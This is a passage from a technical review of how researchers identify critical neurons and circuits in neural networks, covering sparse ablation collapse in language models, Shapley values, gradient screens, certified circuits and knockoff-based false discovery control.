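| Required rise in perplexity | Gemma-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (ε = 1) | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| 100-fold (ε = 2) | 3 | 3 | more than 1,000 |
| 1,000-fold (ε = 3) | 3 | 3 | more than 1,000 |
| 10^10-fold (ε = 10) | 3 | 215 | more than 1,000 |

They chose ε = 1 because the search then succeeded in all three, and they describe the cases above 1,000 as failures to converge. A more natural reading is that Qwen2.5-32B has no small set that causes a true collapse, or at least none that the search can find using this ranking. Even the tenfold rise doesn't occur on every text. On C4, a collection of web pages, masking the 45 neurons raised perplexity from 11.0 to 94, a factor of about 8.5.

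Repeated searches give consistent results once settings such as text length are large enough. In Llama-3.3-70B, the search found between 10 and 39 critical neurons using texts of fewer than ten tokens, but always seven using longer texts. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, it found three using each of 16 texts in five languages. Qin and colleagues report that these were the same neurons each time and that they remained critical in fine-tuned versions of the models.

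This stability suggests that the scores aren't very noisy, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct, because a ranking that puts a4 ahead of a1 for a systematic reason will do so on every text. The method also has no error bound, and it doesn't estimate how many of the listed neurons are unnecessary or how many critical neurons are missing.

### What the masked units are

In a model such as LLaVA-1.5-7b, which describes images, each layer of the language model contains a feed-forward block with three weight matrices. The gate projection and the up-projection expand the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, the hidden neurons, and the down-projection compresses these back to the length of the hidden state. The model then adds the result to the hidden state. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that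 each block in LLaVA-1.5-7b has 11,008 hidden neurons and 4,096 outputs.

Most of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons are outputs of the down-projection. In a block with 11,008 hidden neurons and 4,096 outputs, each output is a weighted sum of all the hidden neurons, and zeroing it removes everything the block would have added to one coordinate of the hidden state. Zeroing a hidden neuron removes only one of the 11,008 terms in each output's sum. It is therefore less surprising that zeroing three outputs breaks a model than it would be if zeroing three hidden neurons did.

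Qin and colleagues' headline comparison, three neurons out of "over 1.1 billion" in Qwen2.5-72B, relies on a puzzling total. They define a neuron only as an index within a layer. Their figures imply about 226 million neurons for Llama-3-8B, but the language part of LLaVA-1.5-7b, which is nearly as large, has about 352,000 hidden neurons (32 layers of 11,008). Counting hidden neurons in Qwen2.5-72B would give roughly 2.4 million, assuming 80 layers of 29,568. Three neurons would still be a tiny share of that total, but several hundred times larger than the published share.

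Qin and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that catastrophic failure is specific to the down-projection and that masking other parts causes only mild damage. Masking the 1,000 top-ranked outputs of the gate and up-projections raised perplexity 17-fold in Llama-3.2-1B and 37-fold in Llama-3.2-3B. Both increases exceed the paper's threshold for a critical set and the increase caused by masking the 45 "critical" neurons in Qwen2.5-32B.

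Even random choices sometimes did serious damage. Over 100 random sets of 1,000 up-projection outputs in Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity averaged 113, with a standard deviation of 191. Starting from a baseline of 18, those two figures are possible only if at least one set pushed perplexity to nearly 500. So some hidden neurons in that model probably matter a great deal, even if it takes more of them to break it. (The corresponding random test for the gate projection is hard to use, because its table repeats at least six figures from the table for ranked masking.)

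### Why zero is the worst value

In two large models, Qin and colleagues multiplied the critical activations by various factors instead of just zeroing them.

| Factor applied to the critical activations | Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 (masked) | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
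| −1 (sign flipped) | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

They correctly present this as confirmation that masking does the most damage. But the pattern is odd if these neurons carry information that the model uses. Flipping the sign turns every high value into a low one, which should give the later layers badly wrong input, yet it does far less harm than zeroing. Halving the activations has little effect. The models seem to depend on these activations being large in magnitude, much more than on their exact value or even their sign.

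That would fit the massive activations described earlier, which Sun and colleagues could replace with their means with almost no effect on performance. Qin and colleagues did not try this replacement. They argue that the critical neurons aren't "scale outliers" because the collapse is the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. This rules out rounding errors as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the activations are unusually large.

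Individual weights in the down-projection can also be critical. In 2025, Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single "super weight" from this matrix raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. A super weight connects one hidden neuron to one output, so masking that output also removes the super weight's contribution. The searches for critical neurons and critical weights may therefore be finding the same mechanism.

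Qin and colleagues distinguish their result from this one by arguing that removing weights only lowers accuracy, while masking neurons destroys language ability. This contrast is weak. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B it went from 9.59 to 42,024, a larger relative rise than neuron masking caused in ten of Qin and colleagues' 21 models. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, but picking the most likely of four fixed answers is much easier than writing text.

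Super weights also show how much the search depends on the ranking method. Yu and colleagues found them by looking for spikes in the activations during a single run. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 texts through OLMo-1B and found nine positions that produced the largest spikes every time, so one run was apparently enough. When they instead picked the largest weights in five other models, zeroing them had no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that not every model has super weights, but it could equally mean that weight size is a poor way to find them.

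A weight can be indispensable to a network without being a good one to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B and left the rest fixed. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

### Collapse in models that describe images

Lu and colleagues ran a similar search on two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7b and InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b. They showed each model 300 pictures from each of ten categories, such as dogs, sofas and trains, with the instruction "Describe the object in this image". Their score for a neuron is

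score = average over images of | ∂L/∂a |^α · | a |

With α = 1, this is the size of the first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing the neuron, and with α = 0 it is the size of the activation. They then masked neurons from the top of the list until perplexity had risen at least tenfold in one step and the match between text and picture, as scored by a separate model, CLIP, had fallen to 22 or lower, about what a random caption gets.

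Masking four outputs of the down-projection or five of the gate projection made LLaVA collapse. The model then produced empty answers or repeated characters, for plain text as well as for pictures. The neurons were the same for all ten categories. Of the four down-projection neurons, two were in layer 1 and two in layer 30, with layers numbered from 0 to 31. Masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

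Masking the five gate neurons raised perplexity on the dog pictures from 2.2 to 8,820, which suggests that the down-projection is not the only fragile part. The activation function after the gate projection maps zero to zero, and its output multiplies the output of the up-projection. Masking a gate output therefore switches off one hidden neuron completely, so these five are neurons in the strict sense.

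LLaVA's result also came from α = 0, which ranks neurons by activation size alone. Qin and colleagues found that kind of ranking ineffective even with 1,000 neurons masked. But the models differ, and Lu and colleagues ranked the neurons separately within each part of the network, which may matter more than the choice of score. A ranking's failure in one model isn't a good reason to discard it for others.

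InstructBLIP seemed much harder to break. It took between 1,000 and 14,400 down-projection outputs, depending on the category, and between 1,200 and 10,600 gate outputs. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the model's robustness and note that it also resists attempts to bypass its safety training better than LLaVA does. But they used different search methods, with α = 1 for InstructBLIP and α = 0 for LLaVA. InstructBLIP might have a critical set of five neurons that α = 0 would have ranked highest. They also masked InstructBLIP's neurons 100 at a time, so the set sizes are approximate, and they counted only sudden jumps between steps as a collapse, so they might have missed an equally large but gradual decline. They acknowledge that their sets may not be minimal and may depend on the data.

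Qin and colleagues describe models that work almost normally until the last critical neuron is removed. In LLaVA, perplexity also stayed steady while the first four gate neurons were removed, but the CLIP score, their second measure, had already fallen from 31 to 21, and the descriptions contained stray fragments such as "archivi". The collapse is still abrupt, but the model was visibly failing before it.

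Masking the parts that process images had a different effect. Lu and colleagues had to mask 17% to 30% of LLaVA's vision encoder, or 61% to 97% of the component connecting the encoder to the language model, before LLaVA's output no longer matched the image, and perplexity rose no more than about fivefold. In InstructBLIP, masking 0.3% to 1.6% of the connecting component was enough.

### Neurons critical to everything and neurons critical to one task

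Both studies look for neurons whose loss ruins every output. Removing a neuron that is critical to only one class, such as "goldfish", or one task, such as translation from French, should damage that class or task and leave the others mostly intact. Earlier researchers have reported neurons tied to particular languages, facts or kinds of image, and Lu and colleagues note that manipulating neurons specialised for areas such as medical images changes performance in those areas only modestly.

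A search for collapse is unlikely to find neurons specific to one kind of object. Losing the ability to recognise goldfish would barely change a model's average perplexity on Wikipedia text, let alone multiply it by ten. Lu and colleagues ran a separate search for each category of object, but in LLaVA all ten searches found the same neurons, so those neurons were not specific to dogs or sofas.

It is easier to make the opposite mistake and take a neuron that the whole network depends on for one specific to goldfish. Masking such a neuron lowers accuracy on goldfish too, so an ablation test that uses only goldfish pictures will rank that neuron near the top. A researcher can catch this by measuring the loss of accuracy on other classes in the same experiment. The four-neuron network only distinguishes positive from negative, so no test could separate neurons that matter to one class from neurons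 that matter to the whole network.

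## Confidence bounds on estimated importance

The searches described so far score neurons on a small number of inputs. Qin and colleagues used one 30-token text, and Lu and colleagues used 300 pictures per category. A different sample would give different scores, and perhaps a different list of critical neurons. If the sample is random, a researcher can bound this error and calculate how confident to be that the neurons ranked highest on the sample would also rank highest with unlimited data. Such a bound covers only sampling error, so it can't show that the score measures the right thing.

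### How many inputs a ranking needs

Suppose a researcher measures a neuron's ablation effect on n independent inputs, and the effect on any one input lies between −1 and 1. Changes in accuracy meet this condition, because an ablation can at most turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits how far the average over the sample can be from the true average:

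P( |sample average − true average| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −n · t² / 2 )

To cover N neurons at once, the researcher adds up N of these probabilities. Setting the total to 5% and solving for n gives

n = 2 · ln( 2N / 0.05 ) / t²

For 10,000 neurons, 2N / 0.05 is 400,000, whose natural logarithm is about 12.9. Keeping the error for every neuron to at most 0.01 (one percentage point of accuracy) therefore requires about 2 × 12.9 / 0.01² = 258,000 inputs.

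| Neurons covered at once | Inputs for an error of 0.1 | Inputs for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 74,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 258,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 350,000 |

The number of inputs needed grows only logarithmically with the number of neurons, N, so covering more neurons takes few extra inputs. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many inputs. The total number of runs can still be large because each neuron is ablated on every input. With 10,000 neurons and 258,000 inputs, this takes 2.6 billion runs of the network.

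If every estimate is within 0.01 of the true effect, a neuron whose estimate exceeds another's by more than 0.02 has the larger true effect. The top 100 are therefore the true top 100 if the 100th and 101st estimates differ by more than 0.02. Often they don't, and the researcher can conclude only that every neuron on the list has a true effect at most 0.02 below the true 100th-largest. No amount of data will separate neurons with equal true effects, such as the duplicates a1 and a2 in the four-neuron network.

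A top-100 list contains 100 neurons even if fewer than 100 matter. To identify neurons with effects above zero, the researcher can instead keep those with estimates above 0.01. The chance of keeping any neuron whose effect is not above zero is then at most 5%, which is a stricter standard than false discovery rate (FDR) control.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the inputs are independent and the range is known, so its bounds are pessimistic. For one neuron and 20 inputs, the bound on the error is 61 points of accuracy. The inequality applies to perplexity or an ordinary loss only if the researcher caps them, because neither has an upper limit. The bound is on the distance from the importance that would be measured with unlimited data of the same kind, so a bound from film reviews doesn't extend to legal contracts.

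### Why selected neurons look better than they are

Suppose that none of 10,000 neurons has any effect, and that each measurement contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest measured effect will be about 0.039, and the top 100 will average about 0.027. These neurons rank highest only because their noise happened to be large and positive.

The same thing happens when neurons do have effects. If the true effects also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the top 100 will average about 0.038 on the data used to select them, twice their true average.

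Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for each neuron are unreliable here, because selecting the highest estimates favours neurons whose intervals are too high. The Hoeffding bound above remains valid after selection because it covers every neuron at once.

A remedy that needs less computation is to select neurons on one set of inputs and measure their effects on a fresh set. The noise in the second set had no influence on the selection, so the new estimates are right on average. For ten selected neurons, the formula gives about 120,000 fresh inputs for an error of 0.01, which means 1.2 million runs instead of 2.6 billion. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Induction Meets Biology*, a study of protein language models, which predict missing amino acids the way text models predict missing words. They used 500 sequences to select components and another 500 to test them.

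Fresh data corrects only the estimated effects of the neurons already on the list. It does not restore neurons that were left out because noise lowered their scores.

### Neuron Shapley

Researchers can control sampling error more easily by using most of the runs on neurons whose place on the list is in doubt. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) combines this idea with a score that accounts for interactions between neurons. Its "neurons" are the filters of image classifiers, and each filter outputs a grid of numbers for an image instead of one number.

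The score comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a reward among players who earned it together. Let V(S) be the network's accuracy when only the neurons in a set S work normally and the rest have replacement values. With N neurons in total, the value of neuron i is

φ(i) = (1/N) · Σ [ V(S with i) − V(S) ] / C(N − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. This equals the average gain in accuracy from restoring neuron i when someone restores all the neurons one by one in random order. A neuron that never changes the accuracy of any set gets zero, and neurons that are interchangeable in every set get equal values.

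In the four-neuron network under zeroing, the process starts with every neuron at zero and an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy rises to 100% once a3 and at least one of the duplicates, a1 and a2, are restored. a3 completes this combination in four of the six possible orders of a1, a2 and a3, so its value is 4/6 of the 0.5 gain in accuracy, or 1/3. a1 completes it only in the order a3, a1, a2, so its value is 1/12. a2 also has a value of 1/12, and a4 has a value of 0.

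| Neuron | Loss of accuracy when zeroed alone | Shapley value with zeros | Loss of accuracy when set to its mean alone | Shapley value with means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/4 |
| a2 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/4 |
| a3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives credit to duplicate neurons, which ablating one neuron at a time misses. The scores still depend on the replacement value. If the replacement is the mean, as in Ghorbani and Zou, the constant a3 drops from first place to a score of zero. Duplicates also split the credit, so if ten neurons could each do the same job, each would get a tenth of the credit and might fall below the cutoff.

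Computing the values exactly would require testing every set of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values instead. They remove the filters one by one in a random order and record how much accuracy falls at each step. Two shortcuts make this computationally feasible.

Truncation stops a pass once accuracy falls below a threshold and gives every remaining filter a contribution of zero for that pass. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to ruin accuracy, so truncation avoided roughly 90% of the runs. Setting the skipped contributions to zero also introduces a small error that the confidence intervals don't cover.

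The other shortcut borrows from the "multi-armed bandit", the problem of finding the best slot machines without wasting money on the bad ones. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value. After each pass, it continues sampling only the filters whose interval contains the k-th largest estimate, with a small tolerance, because only those could still enter or leave the top k. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

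The intervals come from the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance in the sample. If a filter has n samples and its contributions span a range R, the margin of error is

√( 2 · ln(2/δ) · variance / n ) + 7 · R · ln(2/δ) / ( 3 · (n − 1) )

with probability 1 − δ. This helps greatly when most effects are small. In the earlier example with 10,000 neurons, a standard deviation of 0.05 would cut the requirement from 258,000 inputs to about 8,300.

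However, the final list doesn't have an overall confidence level of 1 − δ, because the bound covers one filter at one moment, while the algorithm checks thousands of filters repeatedly. Ghorbani and Zou also presumably stopped their Inception-v3 run before the top 100 met the stopping rule. The k-th filter's interval always contains its estimate, so the algorithm can't stop until that interval is narrower than the tolerance of 0.0001. With δ = 0.1 and R = 1, this takes about 70,000 samples, but they report 3,000 passes.

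The ablation results are better evidence because they come from 25,000 images that were not used in the ranking. Setting the top 10 filters of Inception-v3 to their means lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and doing the same to the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. Removing the top 30 left accuracy no better than chance. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, it took twice as many removals to lower accuracy that far.

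Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their contribution to recognising a single class. Removing the top 10 filters for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 20%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, accuracy fell to 64% and 40%. Each class had only 25 test images, so 8% is two images. Accuracy across all classes hardly changed, partly because they had excluded the fifth of the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy.

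In a SqueezeNet trained to classify faces by gender, the filters with the most negative values were making the network less accurate on a balanced test set. Removing these filters raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. The researchers also ranked Inception-v3's filters by how much they helped an attacker who makes tiny changes to images. Removing 16 of them cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 74% to 67%. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the removal could still succeed.

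In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (May 2026), Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang applied the method to networks that learn a series of tasks and tend to forget the earlier ones. After each task, they freeze the filters with the highest values and train only the rest on later tasks. On ImageNet-1k, a standard image collection, they report gains of 2.88 and 6.46 percentage points over the next-best method that stores no old examples, depending on whether the network is told which task an image belongs to. These gains are evidence that the ranking is useful, but they don't test the confidence intervals.

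### What a gradient screen can miss

Even with a bandit rule, Neuron Shapley took 21 hours on 100 machines for a network with 17,216 filters. Large language models have far more components. Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion on a 1,024-token prompt if each neuron counts separately at each token. Researchers therefore often screen components with a first-order gradient estimate and measure the true effect of only the top-ranked ones. This lets them find components that the estimate ranked too high, but not those it ranked too low to be measured.

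Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common reasons why important components rank too low. First, the network can be in a flat region, where small changes have no effect but large ones do, as when the four-neuron network processes a positive review. Second, a component can affect the output by two routes with opposite signs, so a small error in either estimate makes the total look close to zero. They corrected many of these cases by recomputing attention exactly and blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. Neither correction guarantees a complete list of important components, so they also devised a check on the components left out.

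The check sets aside the top K components and draws random subsets of the others. For each subset, it replaces the subset's activations with their values from a second prompt and records the change in the output. A component's estimated effect is the average change for subsets that include it minus the average change for subsets that don't. One run therefore provides information about every remaining component.

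Kramár and colleagues then test, for each component, the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ. If they can reject this for every component at the 1% level, they conclude with 99% confidence that the screen missed no component with an effect of θ or more. The smallest θ for which they can do this is the upper bound on the effect of any missed component.

Unusually, this procedure needs no correction for the number of components. It can wrongly conclude that nothing was missed only if it rejects the hypothesis of a large effect for every component, including the one that has such an effect. The chance of that is at most 1%, however many other components there are.

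They tried this after setting aside the top 1,024 components. On a single pair of prompts, the bound soon fell to the effect of the largest component the screen had missed. On a larger set of prompts, the screen had missed no components with large effects, and the bound kept falling as they drew more subsets.

The check assumes that the effect of replacing a group is roughly the sum of its members' effects. Suppose the main prompt in the four-neuron network is a positive review and the replacement values come from a negative one. Replacing a1 alone does nothing, but replacing a1 and a2 together flips the output. If each subset includes each neuron with probability 0.1, the check estimates an effect of 0.1 for a1. A researcher would conclude that the screen had missed nothing important, even though the missed pair controls the output.

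The error would be harder to notice with the four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B, where masking any three of them had little effect. A random subset that includes one of the four would include the other three only one time in a thousand. The bound therefore applies to components that matter individually, and a low value doesn't rule out critical groups.

### A bound on the loss after removal

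Pruning means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller. It tests a whole group at once, so any interactions within the group show up in the result. Alvarez (2024), in *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning*, deletes the weights closest to zero and looks for the largest share that is safe to delete. The aim is a guarantee of the form

P( expected loss after pruning ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability refers to the random choice of calibration data, a set of inputs kept for this purpose. The guarantee is "distribution-free", meaning that it makes no assumption about what the inputs look like, except that they are independent draws from one source.

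The procedure starts with no weights deleted and raises the deleted share one percentage point at a time. At each step, it tests the hypothesis that the expected loss exceeds α. If the loss is the error rate, the p-value is the chance that a network with an error rate of exactly α would make as few errors on the calibration set as the pruned network did. The procedure stops the first time it can't reject the hypothesis at level δ. With 9,000 calibration images, α = 3% and δ = 0.05, it can reject the hypothesis only if the pruned network makes no more than about 240 errors, or 2.7%.

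On handwritten digits, Alvarez could delete 65% of a small network's weights with a 3% limit on the error rate, and 78% with a 5% limit. In another test, the pruned network had to agree with the original on 98% of images. A rule that ignored sampling error deleted 73% of the weights, and a rule that corrected for it deleted 71%, but the network pruned without the correction was more likely to fall below 98% agreement on new images. In a network that outlines growths in colonoscopy images, the method could delete only 10% of the weights with a 10% loss limit.

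This guarantee is solid, but it covers the pruned network's performance, not the importance of any particular weight. Alvarez suggests that the method can help assess importance "to some extent". In the four-neuron network, deleting the weights of a4 and a1 leaves accuracy at 100%, and so does deleting those of a4 and a2. Both deletions would pass the test, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither a1 nor a2 matters.

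### How much selections vary on one model

Researchers can also run the whole selection several times on the same network with different inputs and compare the resulting lists. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for circuits in GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The components of these circuits are connections between parts of the network.

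When exact effects were measured in GPT-2-small, one connection and one input at a time, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the average effect for a typical connection. With a fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. A connection that matters on one input may therefore matter much less on another, and the approximation adds further noise.

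To see how this affects the final selection, they bootstrapped each dataset, creating 100 versions by drawing inputs from it at random with replacement. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this score share about 72% of their connections.

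New datasets from the same source gave a higher average of 0.790, and rephrased prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections. They may be right, but a new dataset also has sampling noise, so it isn't clear why it should give more stable circuits than bootstrapping. The averages for rephrased prompts also leave out one of the three tasks.

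More data would not remove all of the variation. On a task about comparing years, seven versions of the selection method were run on the chat-tuned Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs, so by this measure they were about equally good. But the Jaccard index between each of these six and a "median" circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1, so some of them had almost no connections in common.

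Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Pomerants and colleagues report figures for neurons. They ran their selection five times on each of two protein models, using a different random sample of sequences each time, and kept the components that appeared in at least four of the five runs.

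| Model and component | Selected in any run | Selected in at least four runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3, neurons | 9,461 | 3,394 | 36% |
| ESM-3, attention heads | 180 | 149 | 83% |
| ESM-C, neurons | 19,233 | 3,510 | 18% |
| ESM-C, attention heads | 124 | 102 | 82% |

The neuron figures look worse than they are, because a neuron selected only once counts as much in the total as one selected every time. Each run on ESM-3 selected about 2.8% of the neurons in a layer, or somewhat over 5,000 altogether. Roughly half to two thirds of those were among the 3,394 neurons that kept recurring. If each run had chosen 2.8% of the neurons at random, we would expect fewer than one neuron to appear in four of the five runs.

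Still, a single run of the selection would produce a list in which a third or more of the neurons were unlikely to reappear reliably. Pomerants and colleagues suggest that some neurons matter only for particular sequences, and that keeping a fixed percentage in every layer adds noise near the cutoff. Keeping only the recurring neurons is a sensible precaution that requires four more runs. It removes neurons that were selected by chance, but not those selected because of a flaw in the score.

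### Certified Circuits

Recurrence over five runs is an informal check. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turn the same idea into a guarantee that works with any selection method. They start with a set of examples of one concept, such as photographs of crocodiles. They delete each example with a fixed probability and run the selection method on the rest. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is selected.

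The method certifies a component as part of the circuit if it is selected in more than a share τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if it is left out in more than that share. The method abstains on the remaining components and excludes them from the final circuit. Because these shares are estimates, the method requires the threshold to hold with 99.9% confidence.

The guarantee concerns edits to the set of examples, where an edit is adding, removing or replacing one example. The number of edits it covers is the largest whole number r for which

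(deletion probability)^r ≥ 1.5 − τ

The experiments on images use a deletion probability of 0.6 and a τ of 0.95. An edited example is absent from 60% of the runs, so the edit cannot affect those runs. One edit can therefore change at most 40% of the votes, and a component with more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 55%, still a majority. Two edits could change up to 64% of the votes, so the guarantee covers only one. Covering five edits with the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, which leaves few for the selection method to use. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits with larger sets of examples.

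They describe the certified circuit as unchanged under such edits, but this argument shows only that each certified component keeps its majority. That rules out a switch from "in" to "out", but not from "in" to an abstention. Suppose a selection method always includes a certain neuron unless one particular photograph is present. Adding the photograph might reduce the neuron's share of the votes from 100% to 60%. That is below the 95% threshold, so the method abstains and the neuron drops out of the circuit.

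Certification also doesn't show that a component matters. A method that selects neurons by their correlation with the output would choose the idle neuron a4 almost every time, so a4 would be certified. Duplicate neurons can matter and still not be certified. If a search for the smallest sufficient set returns a1 on half of the samples and a2 on the other half, each gets 50% of the votes. The certification method then abstains on both, and the certified circuit contains neither, even though the network needs at least one of them.

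In the experiments, certification made circuits smaller without making them less accurate.

| Network and test | Accuracy: full network | Accuracy: ordinary circuit | Accuracy: certified circuit | Share kept: ordinary circuit | Share kept: certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
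| GPT-2-small, completing a sentence with a name | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2-small, comparing years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

The language results are easy to interpret, since the certified circuits do the same job with fewer connections, but the image results need more caution. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits appear far better than the original network. Anani and colleagues attribute this to the removal of misleading features, such as neurons that respond to wrists in pictures of digital watches. But they test each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. To check for this, one would have to test the circuit on images of other classes and count the false positives.

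## Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

A method can select the same neurons on every resample even if most of them are irrelevant. To bound the share of irrelevant ones, the knockoff filter compares each variable with an artificial copy, called a knockoff, and selects only the variables that predict the output clearly better than their copies. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced Model-X knockoffs, a version of the filter for problems such as finding the genetic variants related to a disease.

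The more familiar approach is to compute a p-value for each variable and apply Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, but this needs accurate p-values. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions, which predict a yes-or-no outcome, with 500 observations and 200 variables. The p-value of a variable with no effect should fall below 0.1% in one simulation in a thousand, but it did so in 15 to 23. In a larger simulation, applying Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to p-values of this kind gave a false discovery rate (FDR) above 50%, against a target of 10%.

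### Null variables and their copies

The variables, such as the activations of p neurons, are X1 to Xp, and the output or label is Y. As before, a variable Xj is null if it adds no information about Y once all the other variables are known, even if it predicts Y well on its own.

A neuron can also be non-null without predicting the output on its own. Suppose two neurons are each 0 or 1 at random, and the output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither neuron predicts the output alone, but each does once the other is known, so neither is null.

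The non-null variables usually form the Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes the rest uninformative about Y. This can fail when some variables are exact functions of others. In an example from Candès and colleagues, X3 = X1 − X2, so any two of the variables determine the third. All three are therefore null, like the duplicates in the four-neuron network.

Knockoffs must meet two conditions:

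1. Exchanging any of the variables with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged.
2. Once the real variables are known, the knockoffs give no information about Y. This holds automatically if the researcher builds them without looking at Y.

Shuffling a neuron's activations across inputs meets the second condition but generally not the first. Suppose neuron 1 determines the output, and neuron 2 is null but correlated with neuron 1. A shuffled copy of neuron 2 loses this correlation, so the real neuron 2 predicts the output better than its copy and looks relevant. A valid knockoff of neuron 2 has the same correlation with neuron 1 as neuron 2 does, so it predicts the output just as well.

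If the variables have a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, there is a formula. Rescale each variable to mean 0 and variance 1, and let Σ be the matrix of their correlations. For an input with activations x, draw the knockoffs from a normal distribution with

mean = x − x Σ⁻¹ S

covariance = 2S − S Σ⁻¹ S

where S is a diagonal matrix with entries s1 to sp. The correlation between Xj and its own knockoff is 1 − sj. The filter works best when this is low, because it is hard for a variable to beat a copy almost identical to itself. But the formula fails if the entries of S are too large. The simplest safe choice, called equicorrelated, gives every variable the same s, equal to twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ or to 1, whichever is less. For two variables, the smallest eigenvalue is 1 minus their correlation (if positive).

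| Correlation between the two variables | s | Correlation between each variable and its knockoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

As the two variables become identical, each one's knockoff becomes a copy of it, and the filter can't select either variable. Candès and colleagues warn that the smallest eigenvalue tends to be extremely small when there are many variables, so equicorrelated knockoffs have very little power. They prefer to optimise a separate sj for each variable.

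### Scores and their signs

The researcher next fits one model that predicts Y from all 2p variables. A common choice is the Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients that sets many of them to exactly zero. If bj is the coefficient of Xj and cj that of its knockoff, the score is

Wj = |bj| − |cj|

A large positive score means the real variable was more useful than its knockoff. Researchers can use other measures of importance, as long as swapping a variable with its knockoff reverses the sign of its score. They can even try both a Lasso and a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) and use whichever predicts better, because the columns given to the models aren't labeled as real or knockoff.

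A null variable's score is equally likely to be positive or negative. By the first condition, exchanging the variable's column with its knockoff's column leaves the joint distribution of the variables unchanged. The relationship with Y also stays the same, because neither column adds information about Y beyond what the other real variables provide. The exchanged data therefore have the same distribution as the original data, but the score has changed sign, so Wj and −Wj must have the same distribution. The same argument applies to any group of null variables. Therefore, given the sizes of all the scores, the signs of the null scores are independent, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative.

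This does not hold for relevant variables, whose scores tend to be positive. The number of negative scores of a given size therefore estimates how many null variables have positive scores of the same size.

### The threshold

If the researcher selects every variable with a score of at least t, the number of null variables selected should be close to the number of null variables with scores at or below −t. That number is unknown, but it can't exceed the total number of scores at or below −t. The filter therefore uses the smallest t for which

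(1 + number of W at or below −t) / (number of W at or above t) ≤ q

where q is the target FDR. It selects every variable whose score is at least t, or nothing if no t qualifies.

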